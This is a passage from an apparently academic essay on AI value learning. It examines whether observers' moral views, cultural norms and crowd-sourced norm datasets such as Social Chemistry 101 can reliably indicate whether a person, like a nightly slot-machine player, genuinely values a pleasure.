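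The table gives each effect as a partial eta squared, which is the share of the variation in people's answers associated with one factor, after setting aside the other factors in the design. The brackets show 95 percent confidence intervals.

| Effect | Original | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1: morality of the change, choice of true or surface self | 0.39 (0.25 to 0.51) | 0.20 (0.16 to 0.23) |
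| Study 1: morality of the change, nine-point rating | 0.33 (0.19 to 0.45) | 0.22 (0.15 to 0.25) |
| Study 2: match between the observer's politics and the change | 0.04 (0.00 to 0.11) | 0.35 (0.29 to 0.41) |

The Study 1 effects are large, though smaller than in the original, which had only 130 participants. On average, people attributed 2.72 of four changes for the better to the true self, compared with 2.14 of four changes for the worse. Observers are therefore willing to see something bad in a person's true self. In a story about a boss, they even attributed the change to his true self more often when it was for the worse (59 percent) than when it was for the better (44 percent).

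In Study 2, liberals gave the liberal changes an average of 6.11 out of 9 and the conservative changes 4.89. Conservatives gave them 5.57 and 6.63. The two groups differed by 1.74 points on the conservative changes but by only 0.54 on the liberal ones. That may be because the liberal changes included a greedy person becoming generous and a vandal leaving abortion clinics alone, which many conservatives would welcome.

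It is less clear why the Study 2 effect grew so much. The original researchers made everybody choose between "liberal" and "conservative," while Lee and Feldman also offered "independent" and "other," which 171 people chose. Independents rated both kinds of change about equally, so forcing them into either group would have diluted the original effect. But this can explain only a little of the growth, because dividing the 160 independents evenly between the two groups shrinks the difference between liberals and conservatives by only about a fifth.

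Lee and Feldman also replaced a slider that ran from 0 to 703 with a nine-point scale, and they collected their data in 2022, when liberals and conservatives may have been further apart. Their participants rated how liberal or conservative each change seemed, which may have kept politics on their minds. *Reply to decision letter reviews* explains that participants did not state their own politics until the end, so they weren't trying to live up to a label they had just chosen. The original figure may also be inaccurate. When Lee and Feldman recalculated one of the published comparisons, they got a p-value of 0.007 instead of 0.04, and the published averages seemed to imply weaker effects than the paper reported. It now seems safe to say that the effect exists, but its size in any given community is uncertain.

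### Personal morals and perceived norms

The tie-breaker is supposed to use shared norms, so it matters whether observers rely on what they think their community accepts or on their own convictions. Lee and Feldman asked participants how well each change fitted social norms. People who thought a change fitted the norms were slightly more likely to see the true self in it, with correlations of mostly 0.07 to 0.21 in Study 1 and 0.10 to 0.30 in Study 2. Even a correlation of 0.30 accounts for only 9 percent of the variation in ratings.

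On some measures there was no relationship. When participants had to choose between the true self and the surface self, the correlations were −0.01 for good changes and 0.02 for bad ones. The questionnaire's wording may explain this. It defined the surface self as what a person has learned from society or others, so participants had good reason to count norms as part of the surface self. The correlations also can't establish the direction of influence, since people who see a change as authentic may come to think of it as normal.

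Still, observers' politics affected their judgments much more than their beliefs about what society accepts did. If a system asks people in a politically divided town about someone's true self, their answers will probably split along political lines, even if everyone can describe the town's norms accurately.

### When evidence about the person makes little difference

Someone who trusts observers could reply that liberals and conservatives disagree about facts. Perhaps conservatives believe that sexual orientation depends more on circumstances, and so reach a different conclusion about Mark by sensible reasoning.

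Cullen tested this explanation in *When do circumstances excuse?* (2018). In this version of the story, Mark has vowed to stay celibate. After a bad fight with his father, he shares a bottle of wine with his friend Bill, and they have sex. As with the slot-machine player, we can read this as something Mark wanted or as a lapse brought on by circumstances. Participants rated four explanations that pointed to Mark, such as that he is gay, and four that pointed to his situation, such as the influence of new friends.

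Among the 364 people who answered the comprehension questions correctly, those with more positive attitudes to gay men tended to prefer explanations based on Mark himself (a correlation of 0.32) and to reject those based on his situation (−0.45). Beliefs about Mark's true self partly accounted for the link between attitudes and explanations based on Mark. Attitudes accounted for at most about 20 percent of the variation in preferences, so they were far from the only influence.

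In a second study, Cullen changed what participants believed about how much Mark's behavior depended on his circumstances. A careful observer would want to know this, because if Mark would have slept with Bill on any evening, the fight with his father explains very little. But these beliefs did not clearly affect which explanations American or Indian participants preferred. In further studies, moral attitudes also predicted how people explained a woman's abortion and a person's conversion to Islam.

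This is probably the most damaging result for the tie-breaker. An observer with strong morals could still be useful if they changed their mind after learning more about the person. But Cullen's participants mostly kept to the explanation that suited their attitudes, even after learning something relevant about Mark.

### Urges, lapses and values

Newman and colleagues looked for the same pattern in judgments about what someone values, whether they are happy and whether they are weak-willed. They began with two stories from earlier work by Knobe and Erica Roedder. In one, Jim lives in a culture that believes in racial equality, and he shares that belief. But he sometimes feels a pull toward discrimination and acts on it, and he wishes the feeling would go away. In the other, Jim lives in a very racist culture and shares its beliefs, but he sometimes acts on a pull toward equality that he wishes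 he didn't feel.

Under Frankfurt's account of second-order desires, the two Jims are alike because each disowns the urge that moves him. But the 54 undergraduates in the experiment judged them differently. On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), they agreed more that the second Jim actually values equality, despite his conscious beliefs (average 4.41), than that the first Jim actually values discrimination (6.63). They saw almost no difference between the two men in how far their feelings or beliefs drew them toward the urge. Their ratings of Jim's true self did differ, and this difference statistically accounted for the gap in "valuing."

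Observers might have a good reason for this. Most people have some sympathy for others, and a pull toward fairness may well reflect something lasting in Jim. Jim also does different things in each version, so the stories about him are weaker evidence of bias than the one about Mark. But a system that used these judgments would be relying on the observers' theory of human nature, and would learn nothing further about Jim.

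People are also more inclined to see a lapse as weakness of will when it leads to wrongdoing. In one story, John, a professional assassin, concludes that he should quit, but the next day the money sways him and he kills someone. In another, he concludes that he should carry on, but a feeling that killing is wrong sways him and he looks for another job. He acts against his own judgment in both. Newman and colleagues used these stories and a similar pair about a robber to ask 139 adults whether John showed weakness of will, on a scale from 1 (disagree) to 9 (agree). The average was 5.73 when he did the wrong thing and 2.74 when he did the right thing.

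In value learning terms, observers attributed John's bad behavior to his planner and his good behavior to a better reward function. This could help the person who loves to dance in the kitchen but feels ashamed of it. Onlookers who see nothing wrong with dancing would probably say that the dancing is genuine and the shame is not, but those who share the parents' disapproval would probably say the opposite.

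### Feeling good and being happy

Happiness seems to be a matter of how someone feels, so it should be easier to judge. In *True Happiness* (2017), Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues told participants exactly how the people in their stories felt. In both versions of one story, a nurse named Sarah feels good almost every day, rarely feels sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied with her life. In the good version, she gives sick children vitamins that taste like candy. In the bad version, the vitamins contain pesticide, some of the children have died, and she likes to think about it as she falls asleep.

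Participants who read one version rated how much they agreed that the person was happy, from 1 to 7. The good characters averaged 6.34 and the bad ones 5.44. The researchers had also recruited academics through professional mailing lists, including 129 people with expertise in happiness or emotion research, and expertise made no detectable difference. Showing people both versions side by side also made no detectable difference, with averages of 6.48 and 5.63.

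Phillips and colleagues then tried to rule out the possibility that people simply dislike calling a bad person happy. If that were the reason, people should be most reluctant to call the worst people happy, but participants rated a white supremacist terrorist as happier (5.74) than a shallow social climber (5.23). The researchers conclude that living a good life is part of what people ordinarily mean by "happy."

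Another of their experiments suggests a remedy. They asked some people whether the character "is happy" and others whether the character "feels good." The character's morality changed the happiness ratings from 6.59 to 5.87 but left the ratings of feeling good almost unchanged, at 6.60 and 6.57. A system meant to learn how the slot-machine player feels should therefore ask whether the player feels good. But participants in this experiment had just read how the character felt. Nobody can give the player's neighbors that information, and if somebody could, the system could use it directly instead of asking them.

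When Phillips and colleagues left the feelings out of the stories, moral judgments affected happiness ratings much more. Good characters averaged 4.65 for happiness and bad ones 2.20, a gap of 2.45 points, compared with 1.36 when the feelings were included. Like the participants who read the stories without feelings, the people who would judge the slot-machine player have no information about how the player feels.

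### The case that morality matters less

Kneer and Haybron (2023) reexamined these data in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness* and came to a different conclusion. They point out that even the bad characters scored well above the middle of the scale, so participants did consider them happy. Of the people who saw both versions, 67 percent gave the good and bad characters the same rating, which means a minority produced the whole difference between the averages.

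Participants' written explanations suggest that many in this minority had inferred hidden distress or illness. One wrote that a man who abuses his niece must be "secretly unhappy." Another bad character is a school janitor who steals from students' lockers to buy alcohol. He does far less harm than the nurse, yet only about 60 percent of participants rated him as happy as his good counterpart, compared with about 80 percent for the nurse. Several had decided he was an alcoholic and therefore couldn't be happy, although the story said he was satisfied with his life.

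The janitor is the character most like our slot-machine player. If people assume that someone who drinks is an addict, and that an addict is miserable, they will probably assume the same about someone who gambles every evening. They may often be right, but an observer who assumes this about every nightly gambler can't help a system distinguish those who dread the casino from those who love it.

Kneer and Haybron wrote stories about wrongs that a whole society approves of, to avoid suggesting that the wrongdoer is ill. Simon owns a plantation in the American South in the early 1800s and keeps many slaves in harsh conditions. Bernard, a doctor in the same region, has cured many people. Both men are cheerful and untroubled, sleep well, and are close to their families. Another pair of stories compares a ruthless tribal warrior with a merciful trader.

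The 164 participants read both stories in a pair. They thought the immoral man was a much worse person but only slightly less happy, by 0.35 standard deviations. About four in five rated the two men as equally happy. When asked directly whether being happy requires being moral, about four in five said no.

*The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, a follow-up with 283 people, compares several wordings and adds the case of a businessman whose work harms people in a distant country. Immorality lowered ratings of being "happy" by 0.36 standard deviations, of "doing well" by 0.43, and of leading "a good life" by 1.02.

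These results are encouraging for asking onlookers about happiness, but less so for asking them about values. By the same measure, ratings of what the two Jims value differ by about 1.1 standard deviations, roughly as much as ratings of a good life. The comparison is rough because the stories are different and only 54 people judged Jim. Still, whether someone really values something may be a more moral question than whether they are happy, and the tie-breaker depends on the question about values.

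### Strict observers and uninformative ones

An observer's morals could distort their verdicts in two ways. An observer who disapproves of gambling might underestimate every gambler's enjoyment but still notice who enjoys it more. Or they might judge every gambler's enjoyment "not genuine", in which case their verdict provides no evidence about whether a particular gambler really values gambling.

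Some evidence suggests that when observers know how a person feels, they judge that person's happiness mostly by those feelings and much less by the person's morals. In an experiment with 403 people, Phillips and colleagues varied both the feelings and the morals of the characters. Changing the feelings shifted happiness ratings by almost four standard deviations, while changing the morals shifted them by about a third of one.

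Faraci and Shoemaker also found that observers respond to a person's history. Their character Tom is a committed racist who sees a Black man fall in the street and spits on him. In one version, Tom grew up on an isolated island where everyone taught him racism. In another, he grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everybody equally, and became a racist anyway. The 307 participants thought the spitting expressed Tom's true self less when he had grown up on the island. When Tom instead went against his beliefs and helped the man up, a racist upbringing did not make the act seem less expressive of his true self.

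Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that people give others the benefit of the doubt only when an outside explanation for a bad act is readily available. If so, observers don't assume that everyone is good deep down, which fits the many bad changes that Lee and Feldman's participants attributed to the true self. But slot machines come with outside explanations, such as the flashing lights, free drinks and the word "addiction," so a neighbor who disapproves of gambling can easily excuse the player by deciding that they don't really want to play.

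Moral approval can also bias observers' judgments. Observers who admire hard work may say that an exhausted charity worker truly values working late, when the person stays because of guilt. A system that responded only to disapproval would intervene too readily with gamblers and leave some overworked volunteers without help.

For the tie-breaker, verdicts that agree with the observer's morals are probably the weakest evidence. When someone who hates gambling says that the player's pleasure isn't genuine, they may be repeating their opinion of gambling. If the same person says, "I hate to admit it, but she loves it," the player has probably done something to convince them. A system could account for this by asking observers what they think of both the activity and the player. It could also use the most common verdict instead of the average, since in Kneer and Haybron's studies a minority moved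 the average while most people's ratings stayed the same.

### How to test observers' accuracy

None of these experiments tested whether observers were right. Mark, Jim and Sarah are fictional, so a few sentences of text are all there is to know about their values. Some of Lee and Feldman's participants complained that the stories included too little about motives to judge the true self. With so little information, people may rely on their own morals more than they would when judging a friend. None of the stories involves gambling.

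Testing observers' accuracy would require real people and some independent evidence of what they value. Researchers could recruit a few hundred people who play slot machines most evenings and as many long-distance runners. Observers generally admire running, but some people run compulsively, through injuries and against their own wishes. Both groups would include people who are content with their activity and people who feel compelled to do it, while observers' moral attitudes to the two activities would differ.

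The researchers could collect four kinds of evidence about each person. They would use phone prompts over several weeks to record how the person felt before, during and after the activity. In a private interview on a calm day, they would ask whether the person wanted to keep wanting it. They would also offer free help to stop, such as a ban from the local casino or a coach who enforces rest days. A year later, they would ask how the person felt about the time spent on the activity.

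No single measure can establish what someone values, as we saw with regret and second-order desires. The researchers would therefore keep only the clear cases, where all four measures agree. This still requires a normative assumption, but people who disagree about the slot-machine player could probably accept it. However, the test would show how well observers do on clear cases, while their help would be most useful to a system in the mixed ones.

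Some weeks in advance, observers would give their opinions of gambling and running, so that the question didn't influence their later answers. They would then watch film of each person doing the activity and talking about an ordinary day. On separate pages, they would say whether the person feels good, whether the person really values the activity, and whether the activity is acceptable. Each person's friends and relatives would answer the same questions, to show whether knowing someone well reduces the influence of morals.

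Suppose there are 100 compelled gamblers and 100 contented ones. Observers who approve of gambling might say the pleasure is "not genuine" for 60 of the compelled gamblers and 15 of the contented ones. If observers who disapprove said this about 90 and 88, their verdicts would be almost worthless. If they said it about 90 and 50, they would be strict but still informative, especially when they called a pleasure genuine, because they would do so for 50 of the contented gamblers and only 10 of the compelled ones.

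A second task could show more directly whether observers judge gamblers harshly or can't tell them apart. Observers would watch a contented gambler and a compelled one side by side and say which was which. Guessing would give a score of 50 percent, and a general dislike of gambling wouldn't affect the score because observers couldn't call both pleasures false. If people who disapprove of gambling did as well as people who approve of it, a designer could correct for their harshness by comparing gamblers only with other gamblers. If the disapproving observers scored close to 50 percent on gamblers but well above it on runners, that correction wouldn't help.

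## Whose norms count, and how far they differ

Even if observers did well on such a test, a designer would still have to decide which people the system should consult, known as its reference group. For the slot-machine player, this group could be all of humanity, the player's country, their town or church, other people who play, or people who know both slot machines and the other ways the player might spend an evening. Choosing among them requires another normative assumption. We can't settle the choice by a vote, because we would first have to decide who may vote.

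### Where most of the world agrees

If the system asks everyone, nobody can pick a convenient set of judges, and the answer doesn't depend on one town's prejudice. But a worldwide verdict means little unless people in different countries judge behavior roughly alike, as they do on ordinary manners.

Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, surveyed 25,422 people in 90 societies. Participants rated how appropriate 15 behaviors, such as kissing, arguing and eating, would be in ten situations, such as a funeral, a bus and a job interview. They rated these 150 norms on a six-point scale from "extremely inappropriate" to "extremely appropriate." Most of the participants who gave their status were students, and the average age was 27, so the samples don't represent whole nations. Ratings varied far more by situation than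 by society. For example, according to Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms*, people all over the world consider listening to music on headphones wrong at a funeral and fine on a walk down the street.

The researchers also asked some participants whether a person who disapproved of each act would object that it was vulgar, that it was inconsiderate or that it made no sense. They then split the societies in half by their values and compared the answers. People who disagree about whether kissing on a bus is acceptable mostly agree about why someone might object to it. The correlations between the two halves were 0.96 for vulgarity, 0.92 for inconsiderateness and 0.88 for lack of sense, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

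Societies differ more in how much these objections matter to them. Eriksson and colleagues measured this with dilemmas, such as whether to cause someone pain or be disloyal to one's kin. Societies scored higher if they put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity. Scores ran from −1.9 in Ethiopia to 1.3 in Sweden. The average rating rose by 0.28 for each additional point, which makes a difference of about 0.9 points on the six-point scale between those two countries. High-scoring societies were more permissive in general but stricter about inconsiderate acts. They were also very slightly more tolerant of vulgar acts, with a standardized effect of 0.02 compared with 0.13 for general permissiveness.

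Disagreement about vulgar but harmless acts matters most for the tie-breaker, even though it is small here. When an act hurts somebody, a system has a reason to discourage it whether or not the person doing it enjoys it. When an act is only coarse, the right response may depend entirely on whether the pleasure is real, and an observer who finds the act disgusting is badly placed to judge that. The setting made little difference to how vulgar an act seemed. Only 9 percent of the variation came from anything other than the act itself, compared with 60 percent for inconsiderateness. However, none of the ten situations was being alone at home, where people do many things that others find vulgar.

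A permissive society isn't always a safe reference group. The societies that valued liberty most were also harsher on behavior that people consider uncommon, so they might disapprove more of a harmless but very odd hobby than of frequent swearing.

### The same player in Italy and France

None of the 150 norms concerns gambling or drinking, and people disagree much more about those subjects. *Americans Especially Likely To View Fellow Citizens as Morally Bad* (Evans, Lesage and colleagues, Pew Research Center, 2026) reports what adults in 25 countries thought about nine behaviors in 2025. Participants could call each behavior morally acceptable, morally unacceptable or not a moral issue. The table gives the share who chose "morally unacceptable" in six countries.

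| Country | Gambling | Drinking alcohol |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 89% | 83% |
| South Korea | 78% | 23% |
| Italy | 71% | 33% |
| France | 32% | 20% |
| Sweden | 32% | 7% |
| Canada | 27% | 10% |

Suppose that the slot-machine player lives in Turin and sometimes drives over the Alps to play in France. The percentages are acceptability ratings, and to get from them to genuineness judgments we need an assumption about how far morals affect verdicts. When liberals and conservatives judged the evangelical Mark, the two groups differed by about 30 percentage points over whether only his feelings were truly his. Suppose, then, that 65 percent of people who think gambling is unacceptable call the player's pleasure "not genuine," and that 35 percent of everyone else does, whatever the player is like. The share who say "not genuine" is then

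Italy: 0.71 × 65 + 0.29 × 35 ≈ 56 percent

France: 0.32 × 65 + 0.68 × 35 ≈ 45 percent

If the player behaves the same way in Turin and across the border, a system that follows the local majority would still treat them differently. In Turin it would conclude that the player acts from compulsion, and would try to keep them at home. Across the border it would conclude that the player enjoys gambling, and would book them a seat.

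The 65 and the 35 are invented, and the result depends on them. If they were 45 and 15, neither country would have a majority against the player, although Italians would still be 12 points more likely to say "not genuine." A designer who wanted to correct for strict countries would need a separate correction for each activity, because South Koreans are strict about gambling but fairly relaxed about alcohol.

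According to Good Faith Media's *North Americans More Accepting of Gambling Than Global Peers* (2026), 30 percent of Canadians call gambling acceptable, while 41 percent say it isn't a moral issue. People in the second group don't condemn gambling, but they may have no opinion about whether gamblers enjoy it.

The Pew figures also show that whoever decides how to weight countries could determine whether a majority disapproves of gambling. If the 25 countries are weighted equally, the median share of adults who disapprove is 49 percent. If they are weighted by population, the overall share is roughly two thirds, because about two in five of these countries' inhabitants live in India, where 83 percent of adults disapprove.

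Polling only people from the player's own nation avoids this problem. They live under the same laws, the player has to get along with them, and pollsters can draw a representative sample. But local authorities can influence what pollsters ask. To satisfy local ethics review, the 90-society survey left out kissing in Saudi Arabia, and kissing, flirting and breaking a religious rule in Kuwait. A system trained on the answers would have the least data on the pleasures where dissent is most dangerous. Many people would also object to being judged by their compatriots. In the United States, 53 percent of adults rate the morals of other Americans as bad.

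### How cultures explain the same act

People who agree about whether gambling is wrong may still disagree about why someone gambles. Macmillan's *12.3 Culture*, part of a psychology textbook, describes a 1984 study in which Joan Miller asked people to explain everyday actions. American adults tended to mention lasting traits of the person, such as selfishness. Hindu adults in southern India more often mentioned duties, relationships and circumstances. Children in the two countries differed much less, which suggests that people learn these ways of explaining behavior as they grow up.

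Later research found similar differences elsewhere. In *Culture and Cause* (1994), Michael Morris and Kaiping Peng compared newspaper reports of the same crimes and found that English-language papers focused more on the criminal's character, and Chinese-language papers more on the situation. In *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm* (2022), participants in Los Angeles and Seoul rated how much the situation, rather than the wrongdoer's personal qualities, had caused six wrongs. The average rating was 3.40 in Los Angeles and 7.06 in Seoul, and the city accounted for 72 percent of the variation. This effect is enormous for a psychology experiment and comes from only about 120 people, so its direction is probably more reliable than its size.

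An observer in Seoul might therefore blame the free drinks and a lonely winter, while one in Los Angeles calls the player a born gambler. The Los Angeles observer's explanation could refer to either the player's reward function or the planner, since an observer who calls someone "weak-willed" or "addicted" is also describing character but is blaming the planner. These studies give us reason to expect different explanations in different countries, but they don't show where observers would call more pleasures genuine.

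People seem to differ less in how they think about the true self. In *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*, De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia that was similar to Lee and Feldman's first study. In all four countries, participants attributed more of the good changes than of the bad ones to the true self, and the gap did not differ significantly between countries. On average, Americans attributed 2.51 of four good changes to the true self and Colombians only 1.68, but Colombians also attributed fewer of the bad changes to it. In a separate experiment, even Americans with a very low opinion of humanity thought that changes for the better reflected a person's true self more than changes for the worse did.

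This is good evidence that the habit isn't just American, though it has limits. The researchers recruited all the participants outside the United States at universities. With 100 to 200 usable participants per country, they could also have missed a moderate difference. An entry in Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club* raises a more basic doubt about this literature. People everywhere may regard morality as central to who someone is, but that is only indirect evidence that they all distinguish a true self from the rest of the person. De Freitas and colleagues supplied that distinction in their questionnaire. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *True-self-as-guide lay theory endorsement across five countries*, did find that people in China, India, Singapore, South Korea and the United States strongly endorse following one's true self when making decisions.

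Strohminger, Knobe and Newman note in *The True Self* that Tibetan Buddhists consider moral traits more central to a person than any other part of the mind, even though they explicitly deny that there is a self. They also predict that if people in all cultures believe the true self is good but disagree about what is good, they should disagree about what belongs to the true self. Liberals and conservatives have already behaved this way when judging Mark. This prediction matters most for choosing a reference group because, if it is right, Italians and the French could use the same reasoning and reach opposite verdicts on the player.

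### People closer to the player

A designer who distrusts national averages could ask people who know the player, such as neighbors and fellow churchgoers. They may have watched the player for years, and they know what else there is to do in town. Asking a local group also makes sense when the system's user has to go on living among these people.

It is hard to decide where to draw the boundary of the group whose norms count. Religion alone is a poor guide to people's moral views. Evans and colleagues found that 93 percent of Muslims in Indonesia consider abortion morally wrong, compared with a third of Muslims in Israel. Among Christians in Europe, the figure ranges from 7 percent in Sweden to 40 percent in Spain. Within a country, women tend to disapprove of gambling more than men do, and older people more than younger ones. A system that consulted local norms could easily get one answer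 from the player's bridge club and another from their football team.

Small groups are also easy to manipulate. A congregation that expels gamblers will soon unanimously oppose gambling. A casino could make a neighborhood appear to support gambling by funding a residents' association and presenting its members' views as those of the whole neighborhood.

Other slot-machine players know how it feels to play and how it feels to drive home afterward. The speed-dating experiment suggests that such experience is more useful than people expect. Experienced players may also notice things outsiders miss. *Microcultural analysis of variation in sharing of causal reasoning*, a study of two small consumer cultures, finds that experts and novices differ reliably in how they explain behavior. An experienced player might see at once that someone who keeps feeding coins into a machine without looking at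 the reels isn't having fun.

But most people who tried slot machines and hated them have stopped playing, so they are no longer in the group. Those who remain either enjoy the machines or can't stop, and both have a reason to call the pleasure genuine. "Player" is also vague, since it could include tourists who try a machine once a year. And if a system needed a list of players to consult, a casino would have an incentive to supply the names of its most loyal customers.

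### Mill's competent judges

In *Utilitarianism* (1861), Mill argued that some pleasures are better than others in kind, not just in amount, and that people who know two pleasures well can judge which is better. These judges can include people who have given one of them up. If all or almost all of them prefer one, "irrespective of any feeling of moral obligation to prefer it," that pleasure is the more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill was confident that such judges would choose the pleasures of the intellect, the feelings and the imagination over merely bodily ones, even if that brought more discontent. He thought that fools who disagree do so because they know only one side of the question.

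This helps the tie-breaker by excluding both people who condemn a pleasure they have never tried and enthusiasts who have never tried anything else. Mill also asks the judges to set aside feelings of moral obligation, which seem to have distorted people's judgments of Mark, though the judges may not be able to do so.

The objection is that whoever decides which judges are competent also decides the answer. Mill admitted that many people who have enjoyed the higher pleasures later give them up for lower ones. He argued that these people must already have lost the capacity for the higher pleasures, through lack of time or opportunity to exercise it, and so no longer count as competent judges. This may well be true of some of them, but if we treat a preference for the lower pleasure as a sign of incompetence, the judges we count as competent will always prefer the higher one.

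Two designers can both say they are following Mill and still reach opposite results, depending on whose preferences they disqualify. Suppose 100 people have spent a year of evenings at slot machines and another year of evenings singing in a choir, and 60 prefer the machines while 40 prefer the choir. One designer disqualifies 30 of those who prefer the machines, on the grounds that addiction has spoiled other pleasures for them, which leaves a majority of 40 to 30 for the choir. The other disqualifies 25 of those who prefer the choir, because their choir belonged to a church that condemns gambling and they may be voting out of duty, which leaves a majority of 60 to 15 for the machines.

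A defender of Mill could set the requirements for judges before anyone votes, and demand separate evidence that a person has lost a capacity, such as no longer enjoying a concert they used to love. This would make it harder to cheat, but it wouldn't help with Carlsmith's bliss machine. Its users know life both with and without it, so on Mill's test their preference for its bliss should decide the question. If we reject that preference because the machine changed them, we should be equally suspicious of the preferences of people changed by years of choir practice.

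Another problem is that Mill's judges say which of two pleasures is better, while the system is meant to identify which one the player values, and the player may truly value the worse one. The judges' reports are evidence about the player only to the extent that the player resembles them.

### Two communities, or a former one

Many people belong to several communities that would judge them differently. One response is to ask all of these communities and average the answers, but if a gambler's church says "not genuine" and their colleagues say "genuine," the result is a tie. Another is to let the gambler pick the community, but this lets them decide the verdict, and they will probably pick the colleagues if they want to keep gambling.

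Observers can also belong to more than one culture, which may make their verdicts unstable. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *New evidence finds young people in Mainland China are now bicultural*, showed people pictures of American icons, such as Abraham Lincoln, or Chinese ones, such as Confucius, and then a cartoon of one fish in front of a group. They asked whether the fish was leading the others or fleeing from them. Among 272 students in mainland China, those who had seen American icons attributed the fish's position more to the fish itself than those who had seen Chinese ones (3.33 against 2.96 on a five-point scale). Students in Hong Kong did the same. Among 258 adults born before 1978, when China began to open up to foreign trade, the pictures made no significant difference.

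Wang and colleagues did not preregister these experiments, and *Experimental priming of independent and interdependent activity* (2017) reports that a related technique had no effect. They also cite earlier work in which people raised in two cultures from early childhood did not switch, perhaps because they had blended the two into one way of thinking. But if the finding holds, a young observer in Nanjing can judge the player in two ways, and the judgment the system receives could depend on what was on the screen a minute earlier.

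People who have left a community raise a harder problem. Strohminger and colleagues report that people generally see a change for the better as the discovery of something that was always there. A woman who grew up in a strict family in Indonesia might move to Canada and start drinking wine with friends most evenings. Her relatives, who think drinking is wrong, will probably say that Canada has led her astray, while her new friends will probably say that she has finally become herself. If she later gives up wine and returns to her religion, her relatives will say she has become herself and her friends will say she has been led astray. Each group could reach its verdict knowing only the direction in which she had changed.

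She would qualify as one of Mill's judges because she has lived both ways. Her opinion of the wine is better evidence than either group's, at least about herself. It is less reliable evidence about other Indonesians, because people who leave a way of life tend to be the ones it suited least. A system that consulted people who had left should therefore also consult people who left and then went back.

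### When the norm changes

Norms also change within a country over time. Evans and colleagues report that 59 percent of Kenyan adults considered divorce morally unacceptable in 2013, compared with 30 percent in 2025. In India, the share rose from 53 to 65 percent over roughly the same period, mainly because more women disapproved. Zeale (2026), a news outlet, reports a Gallup poll in which fewer Americans than before called gambling morally acceptable.

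Everyday manners have changed less. Eriksson and colleagues compared their ratings with those another team collected in 22 of the same societies between 2000 and 2003. Crying had become more acceptable in all 22, and flirting had become less acceptable in all but four, but no behavior's average rating moved by much more than half a point. The more vulgar behaviors tended to become less acceptable, although the researchers had expected them to gain acceptance as societies cared less about purity. The reason may be that people now think of offending others as a way of harming them. Cursing, however, became slightly more acceptable.

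Suppose that in 2013 a system heard a Kenyan woman talk repeatedly about leaving her husband. It asked her neighbors, who thought that no decent woman could really want a divorce, and it concluded that she was only venting. By 2025 the same neighbors might say that she had obviously meant it. On the evidential version of the tie-breaker, at least one of these verdicts was wrong, and the reversal suggests that neither depended much on her. The strict constitutive version has the stranger implication that her values changed when her neighbors changed their minds, possibly without her noticing.

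To correct such a mistake, a system would have to store what the woman said, who judged her and when, not only its conclusions. It is less clear how fast the system should update. If disapproval of divorce in Kenya fell steadily, it dropped below half after about four years, but an average of every answer since 2013 would have taken more than seven years to do the same. Giving recent answers more weight would shorten the delay, but it would also let a brief moral panic overturn what the system had learned about people over many years. Newer norms also aren't always better. A system that always followed the latest poll would have become more willing to believe wives who wanted a divorce in Kenya and less willing to believe them in India, even though it had learned nothing about their marriages.

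## What norm datasets measure

A system that uses shared norms to break ties needs a record of those norms. Over the years, AI researchers have collected millions of human judgments about situations involving things like wedding guests, stolen money and noisy neighbors. If these included judgments about which pleasures are genuine, a designer could apply the tie-breaker to the slot-machine player without running a new survey.

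### Rules of thumb for a five-year-old

Many later projects build on *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020), a collection that began with about 104,000 situations, each one sentence long. Around 32,000 are titles of posts from a Reddit forum for confessions, and 30,000 come from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Another 30,000 come from a collection of short everyday stories, and 12,000 are headlines from the advice column Dear Abby.

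Crowd workers read each situation and wrote down one to five "rules of thumb" that it brought to mind, as if teaching a five-year-old how to behave. Each rule had to name an action and judge it, as in "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." This produced 292,000 rules, with an average length of ten words. Workers then labeled the rules and the actions in them. Three of the labels are easy to confuse:

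| Label | What the worker answered | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|
| Social judgment | Which answer best matches the rule's own judgment of the action? | Five steps from "very bad" to "very good" |
| Anticipated agreement | What portion of people probably agree? | Under 1%, 5–25%, about 50%, 75–90%, over 90% |
| Cultural pressure | How much pressure do you, or those you know, feel about the action? | Five steps from strong pressure against to strong pressure for |

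The first label records the judgment expressed in the rule, not the worker's own opinion. A worker who reads "It's bad to smoke" has to mark smoking as bad, even if they smoke and see nothing wrong with it. They can express disagreement only by estimating that few people agree with the rule. Forbes and colleagues set up the labels this way so that the collection would keep controversial rules and mark them as controversial. But a designer who averages the social judgment labels will get the average judgment expressed in the rules, which may differ from what the workers believe.

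Separating moral judgment from cultural pressure was a good idea. Wearing clothes, for instance, counts only as "expected" on the moral scale, but people face strong pressure to do it in public. A value learner could use this information about pressure. If everyone in town feels strong pressure to go to church, attendance is weak evidence that a particular person enjoys it. The slot-machine player is a harder case because someone who gambles every evening despite strong pressure not to must have a powerful motive, but it could be love of the machines or a compulsion.

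Anticipated agreement is the label most likely to mislead designers, because it looks like a poll result but is, for most rules, one worker's guess at how many people would agree. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) treats it as an estimate of how much of the population agrees, and uses it to separate contested norms from settled ones. Forbes and colleagues did collect guesses from 50 workers for each of 400 rules, and found that women and people in cities guessed slightly higher agreement than others did.

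In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) measured how closely the workers' guesses on these 400 rules matched. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than chance would predict. Alpha was −0.032, so one worker's guess about how popular a rule is gives almost no help in predicting another's. Alpha is also low when the rules are about equally popular, so the workers may not have been guessing blindly. But people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinions, which is another reason not to treat a single guess as a measure of consensus.

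The 137 workers were also a narrow group; 89 percent were white, and 94 percent had spent at least ten years in the United States. Forbes and colleagues acknowledged this and limited their claims to English-speaking cultures in North America.

### Delphi and NormBank

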